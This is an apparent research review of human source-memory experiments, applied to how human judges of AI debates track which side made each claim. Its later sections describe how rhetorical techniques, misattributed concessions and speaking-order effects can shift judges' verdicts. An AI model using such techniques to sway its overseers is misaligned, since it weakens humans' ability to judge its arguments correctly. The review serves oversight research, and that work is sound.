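People don't always adjust their guesses to the frequencies they have seen. Ülker and Bodemer (2026), in *Remembering others' knowledge*, describe an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which 60% of the descriptions of intelligent or unintelligent behaviour matched how intelligent the person looked. When participants had to guess, they chose the match significantly more than 60% of the time.

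The extra memory for surprising information may be smaller or absent in debate. Ülker and Bodemer gave each of 168 participants one simulated study partner, introduced as an expert, an intermediate or a novice, and then showed how much the partner knew about various topics. If surprise helped memory, participants should have remembered an expert's gaps better than an expert's strengths, and a novice's strengths better than a novice's gaps. The study did not find this pattern. Participants remembered an expert's high and low levels of knowledge better than the medium ones. For a novice, only the low levels, which were expected, had this advantage. When participants had to guess, they followed their expectations, overestimating experts and underestimating novices.

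People also have to notice that something is surprising. Schaper and Bayen chose objects that would be plainly out of place in the unexpected room, such as shampoo in a kitchen. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the objects an average of 4.49 for the expected room and 1.10 for the unexpected one. But a debater who has to admit something will usually play it down, as Alice does by mentioning the cable in passing. A judge who doesn't notice that the remark hurts Alice's case has no reason to remember it as surprising.

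People misjudge which sources they will remember. In Schaper and Bayen's first experiment, 55 of the 60 people in the control group predicted better memory for expected rooms than for unexpected ones. Another 60 people first heard a seven-minute explanation of why this prediction is wrong, and 40 of them still made it. In earlier experiments by the same research group, this mistake led people to restudy unexpected pairs more often. A judge with the same habit might usefully reread Alice's admission after noticing that it is odd. But once the judge has attributed the admission to Bob, it seems like an ordinary thing for Bob to say, so the judge no longer has that reason to reread it.

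A judge's hesitation also doesn't reliably reveal a biased guess. Wulff and Scharf tracked participants' cursors as they chose between a young and an old speaker. People with better source memory moved more directly to their answers, with a correlation of −0.36 between source memory and the size of the cursor's detour. The detour was not reliably related to how strongly people relied on stereotypes when guessing.

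### What the model leaves out

In the model, a person either remembers the speaker or has to guess. Schaper and Bayen cite experiments that support this all-or-nothing view, but the theory of Johnson and her colleagues allows for partial evidence. For example, a judge might recall that the cable came up early and that Alice spoke first, which suggests but doesn't prove that Alice mentioned it.

The model also doesn't allow for false memories of the speaker. It assumes that source memory always leads to the right person, so it treats every wrong attribution as a guess. A judge who vividly but falsely remembers Bob raising the cable and one who just guesses Bob both add to the same estimate of $g$. The difference matters for debate because only the second judge has a reason to check the transcript.

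In the standard model, people use source memory only for statements they detect as old. But Ball studied cases in which people recall details such as a location without remembering the item itself. A judge might remember that Alice admitted some weakness in the second paragraph of her opening, without recalling what it was. This would be useful because the judge would know where to look.

Averages can also hide differences between judges. Wulff points out that traditional methods pool the answers of all participants and items, as if everyone remembered and guessed alike. Suppose one judge remembers who made 90% of the claims they recognise and another remembers only 10%, and when they don't remember, both guess the expected side 90% of the time. The first attributes 91% of recognised concessions correctly and the second 19%, so the average of 55% describes neither judge. Newer versions of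 the model estimate each person's values separately while still using information from the whole group. A developer who relied on a single judge would need that judge's own figures.

Finally, people in these tests are given each statement again and asked where it came from. To decide whether Alice contradicted herself, a debate judge must first recall her earlier remark without such a prompt, and may remember the rough idea rather than the original words. The experiments also used separate statements, whereas remarks in a conversation answer what someone else has just said, which can help people work out who was speaking.

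## How often listeners and jurors get the speaker wrong

People who remember a remark from a short conversation usually know who made it. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Sarah Brown-Schmidt and three colleagues measured how often people got the speaker wrong. Overhearers, who listened without taking part, did so more than twice as often as participants.

### Two people talk and a third plays chess

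Brown-Schmidt and colleagues brought 20 groups of three young adults to a laboratory at Vanderbilt University. Two members talked for five minutes about their favourite music while the third sat about four feet away and played chess against a computer. The group then swapped places twice, so that everyone took part in two conversations and overheard one. The other two conversations were about television shows and life in Nashville.

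After participants watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics, the researchers gave them a surprise memory test. Each person had ten minutes per conversation to write down as much of it as possible, word for word, including who said what. The researchers split the transcripts into ideas, the smallest pieces that meant something on their own, and counted an idea as recalled if the person gave its gist. An average conversation had about 1,000 words and 221 ideas.

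| Role | Ideas recalled | Recalled ideas attributed to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| The person who said it | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| The person they said it to | 22.9% | 96.1% |
| The overhearer | 12.1% | 90.0% |

People forgot far more ideas than they attributed to the wrong speaker. Out of every 100 ideas, an overhearer forgot about 88, recalled about 11 with the right speaker and one with the wrong speaker. Assuming that overhearers guessed at random between the two speakers when they had forgotten who spoke, they actually remembered who had said about 80% of the ideas they recalled. On the same assumption, the people the remarks were addressed to remembered the speaker for 92% of the ideas they recalled.

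Overhearers were nearly as good as participants at avoiding invented content. Excluding comments people added about the conversation, about 92.5% of the ideas overhearers wrote down matched something in it, compared with 95.8% for participants. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues suggest that knowing the gist of a conversation helps people reconstruct what was said more than who said it.

People had more trouble recalling ideas from late in a conversation than from early in it, but they attributed the early and late ideas they recalled about equally well. Only five minutes separated the first remark from the last, so all the ideas were almost equally old by the time of the test. A claim's position could matter more in a debate that takes an hour to read.

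Longer ideas were easier to recall and to attribute, but a debater's most damaging admission may be very short, like the remark in the software-patch debate that names inside zip archives don't pass through the check.

### Is a debate judge an overhearer?

A judge who reads a finished transcript is like an overhearer in that the judge can't join in. But debaters write for the judge, while friends chatting about music don't choose their words for the person playing chess. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues make a similar point about courtrooms, where a prosecutor and a witness talk to each other but phrase what they say so that the judge and jury can follow it. A judge who can question the debaters is even closer to being a participant. The figures of 90% and 96% are therefore both reasonable starting points for a debate judge.

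Several features of the experiment probably made the overhearers worse than a judge would be. They were busy with chess and had no reason to expect to need to remember the conversation. The conversation was also mundane, and people may remember surprising or improper statements better. Because every overhearer was playing chess, the experiment can't show how much of the gap between 90% and 96% came from the game and how much from not taking part.

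Other features made the task easier than judging a debate. The overhearers could tell the speakers apart by voice and look up to see who was talking. They also talked with both speakers themselves, before or after the conversation they overheard. A remark about a favourite band is easier to connect to a particular person than a claim about file names, and two copies of one AI model don't differ in voice or tastes.

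The scoring may further overstate the overhearers' accuracy, because the researchers checked the speaker only for ideas that people recalled without help and for which they named a speaker. Overhearers named no speaker in 66 cases. Counting these as failures would lower their accuracy from 90% to about 86%.

The ideas that nobody prompted them to recall matter more. A debate judge constantly meets old claims again, because one debater refers back to them or the judge scrolls up. The judge will then recognise many claims that would never have come to mind unaided, and memory for who made them is probably weaker. Suppose the researchers had shown the overhearers all 221 ideas and asked who said each one. If the overhearers had known nothing about the speakers of the ideas they failed to recall, and had guessed between two people, their score would have been

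$$0.12 \times 0.90 + 0.88 \times 0.50 \approx 0.55.$$

This is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The real score would lie somewhere between 55% and 90%, because people who fail to recall a remark can often still recognise it and know who made it. The 90% figure applies best to claims that a judge recalls unprompted, such as those that come to mind while writing a verdict.

The overhearers also varied widely, from one who recalled less than 0.5% of a conversation to one who recalled 38%. Even among people who took part, the best recalled only 44%. A developer choosing human judges could expect some to remember many times more of a debate than others.

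### Remembering whom one asked

A judge who questions the debaters has to remember whom they asked each question as well as who made each claim. Destination memory is psychologists' term for memory of whom one has told something. Gopie and MacLeod (2009), in *Destination Memory*, compared it with source memory in 60 students at the University of Waterloo.

Half the students read 50 facts aloud, each to a picture of a different famous person. The other half saw the same kind of pictures and read facts that the famous people were supposedly telling them. Both groups then saw 40 pairs of a face and a fact. Half were original pairs, and half were new combinations of faces and facts they had seen before.

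Students who had received the facts accepted 80% of the original pairs of person and fact, and wrongly accepted 20% of the new combinations. Students who had told the facts accepted 74% of the original pairs and 30% of the new combinations. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives scores of 0.60 for the receivers and 0.44 for the tellers. Both groups recognised the facts themselves about equally well, so the tellers had mainly forgotten which fact went with which person.

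Gopie and MacLeod think that tellers attend to what they are saying and have less attention left for the listener. Two further experiments fit this explanation. Students who told the faces personal facts, such as their own zodiac sign, scored 0.21, compared with 0.45 for those who told them general facts. Students who said the famous person's name before telling the fact scored 0.50, compared with 0.36 for those who didn't.

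Suppose the judge in the patch debate asks A whether the program checks names inside archives, and A talks about something else. Two rounds later, the judge remembers that the question went unanswered but thinks it was put to B, and so holds A's evasion against B. This mistake is especially likely with a neutral question, which could have been put to either side, because a question that challenges a claim usually shows which side it was for.

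A judge has only two debaters to keep straight, far fewer than the 50 famous faces each student saw, so the problem is probably smaller for judges than the experiment suggests. Judges can also easily protect themselves by starting each question with the name of the side they are asking. They will probably remember the question itself fairly well. People in the Vanderbilt conversations recalled more of what they had said than of what their partners had told them. Several earlier studies found the same, though not all did.

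### Do people remember the side when they forget the person?

When only two people are talking, a listener who forgets which of them made a remark knows nothing else about its source. In a larger group, the listener may still remember which camp the speaker belonged to. Shelley Taylor, Susan Fiske and two colleagues developed a way to detect this, now known as the "who said what" method. People watch a group discussion, then match each statement to a photograph of the person who made it. If they sort the speakers into groups, they should confuse members of the same group with each other more often than they confuse members of different groups.

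In the first experiment in *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping* (Taylor, Fiske and colleagues, 1978), 21 white students listened to a 15-minute discussion of how to publicise a play and saw a photograph of each speaker as he talked. The speakers were three black men and three white men, who each made six suggestions. On average, the students attributed 25.4 of the 36 suggestions to the wrong man, compared with the 30 errors expected from random guessing.

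Listeners confused speakers of the same race more often than speakers of different races. A wrong answer could name any of three men in the other racial group but only two in the same group, so Taylor and colleagues reduced cross-group errors by a third to make the comparison fair. After this adjustment, there were 8.7 cross-group errors and 12.4 within-group errors. In a second experiment, with three men and three women discussing voter turnout, listeners likewise confused speakers of the same sex more often.

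The correction is right for testing whether people sort speakers into groups, but the uncorrected number shows how often a statement ends up with the wrong group. That number was 13 out of 36, so the students chose the right group for 64% of the suggestions, not much better than the 50% they would have got by chance.

All six men were working on the same campaign, so these two groups weren't on opposing sides. Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made the opposition explicit in *Can race be erased?* (2001). They showed students photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had fought the previous season. Each man "said" three sentences from a heated argument, such as "you were the ones that started the fight", and the two teams took turns. The researchers asked the students only to form an impression of the men. After a minute's distraction, the students had to match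 all 24 sentences to the photographs.

In one version, all eight men wore the same colour shirt, so the students could tell who was on which team only from what the men said. In another, each team had its own colour. After a correction like the one for the publicity discussion, the students confused teammates more than opponents in both versions. The corrected averages were 5.5 errors between teammates and 4.6 between opponents when the shirts were identical, and 6.9 and 2.3 when each team had its own colour.

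Kurzban and colleagues had halved the cross-team errors to correct for the larger number of opponents a student could choose. Without that correction, students attributed about 9.2 of the 24 sentences to the wrong team when the shirts were identical, and 4.6 when the teams wore different colours. They therefore chose the right team 62% of the time with identical shirts and 81% with team colours.

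The researchers gave other students the same sentences on paper, with a name next to each, and asked them to work out the teams. Of these students, 70% made no mistakes, and all but one of the rest made only one. Readers who had the text in front of them and knew what to look for could easily tell the sides apart, so unclear sentences don't explain why viewers who were just forming an impression often couldn't remember the sides a few minutes later when the shirts were identical.

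Each team had two black and two white men, and the students also confused men of the same race with each other. They did so less when the teams wore different colours. In a repeat of the experiment with new photographs, the racial pattern was no longer statistically detectable when shirt colour marked the teams. Kurzban and colleagues take this as evidence that people look for whatever distinguishes one alliance from another and pay less attention to features that don't. If so, judges of AI debates should readily sort claims by side, because the most obvious thing about the debaters is that they oppose each other.

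In *Constituents of political cognition* (2015), Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues showed students four Republicans and four Democrats giving their views on 12 issues, including health care, gun control and taxes. The students grouped the speakers by party without being asked to, even though none of the speakers attacked or answered another.

If the test had shown party buttons in the photographs and used plainly partisan statements, students could have matched the two by party without remembering anything. The researchers therefore gave them either the buttons or the partisan wording, but not both. Debate judges can freely use this shortcut by assigning each claim to the side it favors, which works for most claims but fails for concessions.

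This design could help researchers test memory for concessions directly, because each speaker's full statement had two parts, and the first was neutral or leaned towards the other party. The Republican on health care, for example, began by worrying that people would "get sick and lose all their money" before calling for a free market. Researchers could compare how often people attribute these openings and the partisan endings to the wrong party, to measure how much harder it is to attribute remarks that sound like the other side.

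### From eight speakers to two

Most AI debates have one speaker on each side, so a judge who gets the speaker wrong also gets the side wrong. This error is more harmful than confusing two teammates, which would rarely affect a verdict.

The table shows how often people in the experiments attributed a statement to the right speaker. The last column squares each rate to give the chance of correctly attributing both statements in a self-contradiction, assuming the errors are independent.

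| Experiment | Speakers | Right speaker or side | Both statements right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, people addressed | 2 | 96% | 92% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, overhearers | 2 | 90% | 81% |
| Kurzban and colleagues, team colours | 8 on two teams | 81% | 65% |
| Taylor and colleagues, publicity discussion | 6 in two racial groups | 64% | 41% |
| Kurzban and colleagues, identical shirts | 8 on two teams | 62% | 38% |
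| Guessing between two sides | | 50% | 25% |

The first two rows look much better than the others partly because they cover only statements that people recalled unaided. The other experiments asked about every statement, including those people had forgotten. By that standard, the overhearers might have scored as low as 55%. The number of speakers also matters. With eight people saying three sentences each, viewers had little chance to learn who was who, whereas a debate judge sees the same two names repeatedly.

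A debate judge asked which side made each claim would therefore probably do better than the viewers who saw identical shirts, who chose the right team 62% of the time. The judge has fewer speakers to learn, sees a label on every speech and has a good idea of what each side would say. Accuracy of 90% or more seems realistic for claims that fit their side. Of these advantages, only the label clearly helps with concessions, and the judge may not remember it.

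Knowing about the test in advance doesn't reliably reduce errors. Half the students who watched the publicity discussion knew that they would have to match suggestions to speakers. They got 11.6 right on average, compared with 9.7 for the other half, a difference that could be chance. They also attributed nearly as many suggestions to the wrong racial group. In the experiment on voter turnout, the warning did reduce errors. Taylor and colleagues point out that this discussion was shorter, at four to six minutes instead of 15, and that its speakers more or less listed their suggestions. People who try to remember who said what may succeed only when the discussion is short and orderly.

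### Jurors who mistake news for evidence

Of the people in these experiments, jurors have the task most like a debate judge's, because they listen to two sides that want opposite verdicts and have to choose between them. But courts want jurors to decide on the evidence alone, so most research on their source errors has tested whether they mistake things they read in the news for things they heard at the trial, rather than whether they confuse which side said what.

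In *Effects of Pre-Trial Publicity and Jury Deliberation on Juror Bias*, Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant (2007) gave some mock jurors news articles damaging to a murder defendant and gave others unrelated articles. All of them later watched a video of the trial, then reached a verdict either in groups or alone. Each juror then said whether particular pieces of information had come from the trial or from the articles.

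Mock jurors who had read the damaging articles were more likely to attribute information from the news to the trial. The articles also affected their verdicts, the sentences they chose and how credible they found the defendant. A debate judge could similarly credit B with proving a point that the judge had read elsewhere and B never mentioned, so A would have had no chance to answer it.

It is less clear that such errors cause bad verdicts. Mock jurors who mistake more of the publicity for trial evidence also tend to be more convinced of the defendant's guilt, but the publicity could cause both effects separately. Ruva and McEvoy (2008), in *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making*, found that a delay led mock jurors to make more source errors but didn't change their ratings of guilt. If source errors were the main cause of the bias, the ratings should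 have changed too. The publicity seems to have affected guilt ratings partly by changing how credible jurors found the defendant and how they rated the lawyers.

One possible explanation is that the jurors formed their opinions before their memories faded. A juror who decides during the trial that a defendant is lying doesn't need to remember later why they thought so. The same could happen in a debate if judges update their opinions after every round, while they still remember who made each claim. Forgetting the speaker afterwards would then do little harm, unless the judges later needed to know who said what, for example to notice that a debater had contradicted themselves.

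The experiments with publicity may also understate the damage from attribution errors in debates. A juror who mistakes a news report for trial evidence gives some weight to information they should have ignored, but that information still points towards guilt. A judge who attributes A's admission to B treats strong evidence against A as a routine accusation by an opponent. None of these juror experiments measured how often jurors confuse the prosecution's claims with the defence's, which would be the closest parallel.

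### Whether talking it over helps

A group of judges might catch each other's mistakes, and courts rely on jurors to do this. According to *Memory and Jury Deliberation*, courts urge jurors to trust their collective memory over their notes or a written transcript, even though psychologists have done very little research on how jurors remember testimony together.

Pooling memories could in principle help a great deal. In the three-person conversations, Brown-Schmidt and colleagues found that individuals recalled 12% to 30% of the ideas, depending on their role, but 46% were recalled by at least one of the three. All three recalled the same idea only 3% of the time, so each person had a good deal to tell the others.

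Mock juries gained much less from discussion. *Does jury deliberation really improve jurors memories?* (2002) describes an experiment that tested jurors' memories before and after deliberation and tracked what they discussed. Deliberation corrected some errors and introduced no distortions, but memory improved only slightly overall. One reason was that the jurors didn't think their memories had gaps, so they didn't use the discussion to fill them. Another was that the jurors who controlled the discussion weren't always the ones who remembered the trial best.

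The jurors most likely to change their verdict were those least confident in their memories, rather than those whose memories were least accurate. A juror who confidently misremembers can therefore hold out against one who remembers correctly but is unsure.

Ruva and colleagues found that jurors still mistook publicity for trial evidence after deliberating, an error the researchers considered critical. Deliberation did affect the jurors' verdicts, their confidence in their answers about sources, and their memory of where information came from when it really came from the trial.

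Psychologists have also worried that deliberation might make jurors forget, because talking about some parts of an event can make related parts that go unmentioned harder to remember. Jay, Stone and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in jury deliberations in *Inherently Helpful or Potentially Hurtful*, and their results suggested that deliberation did not make jurors forget. So far, deliberation seems to help memory slightly.

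How much a panel of debate judges would improve on a single judge depends on how its members combine what they remember. In the bridge debate, a judge correctly attributed 95% of the claims that fitted the speaker's side but only 55% of the concessions. If three such judges voted on who made each claim, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 99% of the fitting claims but only 57% of the concessions. Voting barely helps with concessions because all three judges tend to guess the same wrong side.

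A discussion could in theory do much better than a vote. Each judge in that example truly remembered who made half of the claims, so at least one of the three remembers the speaker of any given concession with probability

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875.$$

If the other two always deferred to that judge, the panel would get almost 88% of concessions right. But they would first have to tell which of them remembered and which were guessing. The mock jurors weren't good at this, because who changed their mind depended more on confidence than on accuracy. If the three judges disagree about who made a claim, they at least have a reason to look it up.

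## What reading load, length and speaking order do to tracking

The overhearers in the Vanderbilt conversations may have misidentified more speakers partly because they were playing chess. A technical argument can take up just as much of a debate judge's attention. In the software-patch debate, the judge has to work out why a long file name is dangerous, how a zip archive is involved and whether A's remark about archives matters, while also noticing that A made the remark.

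### The cost of linking a claim to a side

Psychologists have used second tasks to test whether linking two things in memory takes more attention than remembering either one.

Castel and Craik (2003), in *The Effects of Aging and Divided Attention on Memory*, showed 64 students at the University of Toronto 130 pairs of unrelated words, each for four seconds. Half the students also listened to a stream of digits and called out every run of three odd digits. Afterwards, the students said whether they had seen particular words in one test, and whether they had seen two words together in another. Some pairs in the second test combined words from two different original pairs. Accepting one of these is like remembering a claim but crediting it to the wrong side.

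| Test | Attention while studying | Accepted what they had seen | Accepted what they had not seen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | Full | 54% | 17% | 37 points |
| Single words | Divided | 37% | 21% | 16 points |
| Word pairs (original or recombined) | Full | 63% | 17% | 46 points |
| Word pairs (original or recombined) | Divided | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

With the second task, the students' scores fell by a little over half for single words and by about three quarters for pairings. Castel and Craik calculated these losses from the unrounded figures as 0.21 and 0.34. When other students only had to call out every nine, the losses were 0.03 and 0.09, and the difference between those two losses could have been due to chance.

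Troyer and colleagues (1999) tested memory for sources more directly in *Source memory and divided attention*. People tried to remember words and either the voice that had spoken each word or its location, while tapping a finger or reacting to signals on a screen. This second task harmed memory for the source more than memory for the word. Remembering the source also slowed people down on the second task more than remembering the word did, which suggests that it took more attention.

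Other experiments had different results. Naveh-Benjamin, Guez and Shulman found that distraction did not harm young adults' memory for associations more than their memory for individual items. *The Effects of Divided Attention at Encoding and at Retrieval* (Greene, Martin and Naveh-Benjamin, 2021) tested memory for items and for several features of their source, and found that a second task during study harmed source memory less than item memory. Distraction during study clearly harms source memory, but psychologists haven't established that it harms source memory more than item memory.

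Even if distraction harmed memory for claims and memory for speakers equally, a judge would have to guess the speaker for a larger share of the claims they recognise. Suppose a judge with full attention recognises 80% of the claims in a debate and remembers the speaker for 60% of those. If distraction cuts both rates by a quarter, to 60% and 45%, the judge has to guess the speaker for 55% of the claims they recognise, instead of 40%. As in the bridge debate, such guesses are usually right for ordinary claims and usually wrong for concessions.

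Distraction harms memory most when it happens during reading. In four experiments, Craik, Govoni and colleagues (*The effects of divided attention on encoding and retrieval processes*, 1996) found that a second task during study greatly reduced later memory, while a second task during the test reduced it little or not at all. Castel and Craik likewise found that students distracted during both study and test remembered pairings about as well as those distracted only during study. Quiet time to think before the verdict will therefore not help a judge remember which side made a claim if the judge never linked the two while reading.

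Craik, Govoni and colleagues also found that people could protect their memory during study by giving it priority over the second task. A judge could similarly concentrate on who is speaking, but might then fail to understand the argument, which is the judge's other task.

The kind of error matters too, because a judge who knows they have forgotten who made a claim can look it up. The distracted students mostly forgot pairings and seldom formed false ones. They accepted more recombined pairs than the other students, but they also accepted more pairs of entirely new words, so much of the increase came from a greater readiness to say yes. Castel and Craik found a different pattern in 32 healthy adults with an average age of 70, who studied with full attention. These older adults recognised single words as well as the students did, but accepted 40% of the recombined pairs, compared with the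 students' 17%. Retired experts recruited as judges may therefore remember the claims well but be mistaken more often about who made them. The difference could be smaller in a debate, because a claim is easier to connect to a side than one random noun is to another.

### How many disputes fit in mind at once

In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments on working memory and estimated that young adults can hold about four chunks in mind when they can't rehearse them or group them further. A chunk is a set of items that a person treats as one, so "FBI" is one chunk for someone who knows the abbreviation and three for someone who doesn't.

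By the end of the patch debate, the judge has about four disputes to weigh: whether one check can protect every place that copies a file name, whether names in archives escape it, whether five test names were enough, and whether the failure of the previous patch counts against this one. For each, the judge needs to know what A said, what B said and whether either has answered the other. A programmer may hold each dispute in memory as one chunk and barely manage all four. Someone new to the subject may need one chunk for A's claim and another for B's reply, and can then hold only two disputes.

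A reminder can bring claims outside this limit back from long-term memory. But to notice a contradiction, the judge has to hold both statements in mind at once. When A says in turn 5 that the program checks every file name, the judge has to recall the admission from turn 2 and remember that A made it.

Longer debates make this harder faster than their length suggests. A side that has made $n$ claims could have contradicted itself in any of

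$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of claims. With five claims there are 10 pairs, and with 50 there are 1,225. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, and nobody would check them all. In practice, the judge depends on the new claim to bring the old one to mind, and with 50 claims there are many more that it could bring to mind instead.

Real judges are therefore close to the one Irving and colleagues imagined, who can follow only three statements at a time. They argued that good debaters would get around this limit by bringing the deciding statements together. By Cowan's estimate, judges depend more on debaters doing this.

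### Rhetoric in 68 detective debates

Liu and colleagues tested how debaters' rhetorical techniques affect human judges. They made four ordinary debates from four detective stories, and 64 more in which one side used a rhetorical technique. They changed only that side's argument and rebuttal, leaving its opening and all the opponent's speeches as they were in the ordinary debate. The side using the technique accused the real culprit in half of the 64 debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

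The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They then recruited 400 people online and paid them a bonus for a correct verdict. They excluded 31 people who read implausibly fast or failed a question about the story, leaving 369 judges who each read one debate.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side |
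|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Used many more words and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts in its opening statement | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic-sounding terms | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as offering only two options | 7.1 points |
| All four together | | 8.6 points |

The combined shift is unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for single techniques are much less certain. Even the largest, for verbosity, was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.8 to 22.3 points.

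The 8.6 points are half the gap between two groups of manipulated debates. When the first speaker used the technique, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used it. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker, so relative to those debates the techniques helped only second speakers. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the 70.8% may be too high by chance, and it is unclear how much a first speaker gains from rhetoric.

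The researchers selected debates that had already moved an AI judge, so the same techniques would probably have an effect smaller than 8.6 points without selection. But training debaters on verdicts would also select for speeches that move judges, so the selected debates may be a fair guide to what trained debaters would produce.

Across all debates, the judges were right only about half the time, as if they had guessed. Liu and colleagues had made the task hard by choosing as the wrong answer the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty. Judges with so little idea of the truth may be especially easy to sway. Even the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

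### Forgetting or persuasion?

Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the judges remembered who had said what. Judges could go back to any turn they had already opened. The debates were also short, at about 600 to 800 words in all. This length is implied by the minimum time judges had to spend on the six turns, which was 61 to 83 seconds at an assumed 600 words a minute. So a judge in this setting could be swayed without having forgotten anything.

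Persuasion best explains why jargon and fallacies work. Calling a footprint "trace evidence" gives the judge nothing more to remember, and a false choice between two explanations works even on a judge who remembers every word. Verbosity could also work through memory, because an extra reason and extra words draw the judge's attention away from the opponent's points. Anchoring could too, since a judge who reads the same facts several times will remember them better.

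If memory played a large part, verbosity and anchoring should have had bigger effects than jargon and fallacies. Their effects were 3 points larger on average, but the uncertainty in that difference is nearly twice as large. The experiment had too few judges to show whether memory played a large part.

The judges were asked which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. Only 88 of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate named the correct side. These 88 had chosen that side as the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but the judges answered this question after giving their verdicts, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have ruled against it. The 88 were no better than the others at finding the culprit.

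Liu and colleagues also sorted 242 judges' written reasons by the kind of evidence they relied on. Among judges of manipulated debates, eight relied mainly on an inconsistency, and only two of them chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 of the other 188. This is weak evidence that judges who watch for contradictions resist rhetoric, because it rests on only eight people. If they had been like the others, a result this low would still occur about 3% of the time, and the researchers compared several kinds of reason, which makes a chance finding more likely. All eight had also read the easiest of the four stories.

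The researchers' category covered inconsistencies in the story or in testimony, so these weren't necessarily contradictions between a debater's own statements either. In that story, a mother says that her missing son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but his friends have seen it in his locker at school. A judge who notices this has caught the mother in a lie, whichever debater mentioned the locker.

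The written reasons suggest that most judges approached the debates in this way. Only 17 of the 242 mainly assessed the two sides' arguments. The rest mostly discussed questions about the suspects, such as who had the opportunity, what the physical evidence showed or who had behaved suspiciously. In the story about a stolen diamond necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, such as high-heel marks in a carpet, were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Heel marks point to the same suspect whichever side brings them up, so judges had less need to track the speakers in these cases than they would in a debate over code they can't read.

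### An advantage for the first speaker

Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% (32 judges) and 32% (40 judges).

The design makes these figures hard to interpret. The correct side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. The comparison between speaking orders is therefore also a comparison between stories, and the second pair may simply have been harder. The verdicts of the 242 judges whose reasons the researchers sorted show how much the stories differed:

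| Story | Correct side spoke | Judges who were right | Judges who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 49% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 71% |

In three of the four stories, a clear majority of the human judges chose the first speaker, and in the fourth they split evenly. This fits a preference for the first speaker, but with only four stories it could also be a coincidence. In the ordinary debates, the six AI judges chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. This gives some further support for a preference among the human judges, because it suggests the first speakers' cases weren't obviously stronger. But people and AI models may find different stories difficult. Running each debate in both orders would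 show whether speaking order made the difference.

If the first speaker's advantage is real, memory could explain part of it, since people in the Vanderbilt conversations recalled more of what they had heard early on. But the judges could reread these short debates, and the first speaker has another advantage that doesn't depend on forgetting. The judges hadn't read the story, so the first speech gave them their first picture of what had happened. They could then fit later facts into that picture, even while remembering that the second speaker had described events differently.

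Speaking order may not always favour the first speaker. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns because of evidence pointing to a bias towards the second. A developer would need to know the direction of the bias for that kind of debate and judge before correcting for it by adding a fixed number of points to one side.

### Do longer exchanges lead to worse answers?

Evidence from conversations with AI models seems at first to show that length does harm. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a language model, and found that people and model together did better than either alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used the transcripts to count how many messages people had sent before answering.

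On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in many subjects, people sent an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered wrongly. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people did best when they sent none. Bowman and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the study with a stronger model. On QuALITY, a test about long stories that people had no time to read in full, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of messages and accuracy in either study.

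Length need not have caused the errors on MMLU, because harder questions could produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers. Suppose half the questions are easy, and people send four messages and get 90% right. The other half are hard, and people send six messages and get 50% right. The number of messages has no effect on anyone's answer. Even so, the average number of messages is

$$\frac{0.45 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 6}{0.70} \approx 4.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.05 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 6}{0.30} \approx 5.7$$

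for correct and wrong answers respectively. These invented figures come close to the real ones.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people on MMLU answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Those who knew the answer would have needed few messages or none. On QuALITY, nobody could know the answer in advance, so no quick, correct answers could create the pattern. This explanation fits both results, whereas if long conversations generally did harm, it should have appeared on both tests.

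The transcripts also can't show whether length makes people confuse two sides, because people were talking to only one model. A similar study of debates would have the same problem with difficulty if judges could decide when to stop, as they could in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Judges would keep the hardest debates going longest and get more of them wrong, whether or not they had lost track of the speakers. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to randomly assign judges to a short or long debate on the same question. They would also have to ask judges which side had made each claim, since a drop in accuracy alone could come from fatigue or the additional arguments.

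## How rebuttal, quotation and repetition blur who claimed what

To attack a claim, a debater usually has to repeat it. Suppose A says in the software-patch debate that the program checks every file name, and B replies, "A says the program checks every file name, but it doesn't." The same words now appear in both sides' speeches. A judge who later remembers reading them in B's speech, but not the denial, could think B accepted the claim. Under Barnes and colleagues' rule about claims that both sides accept, B's rebuttal would then help establish the claim it attacked.

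Repetition can also make a claim more convincing to people who remember who made it. Better records of who said what would not help them, so it matters whether an experiment shows this effect or judges misattributing claims.

### Remembering the claim without the denial

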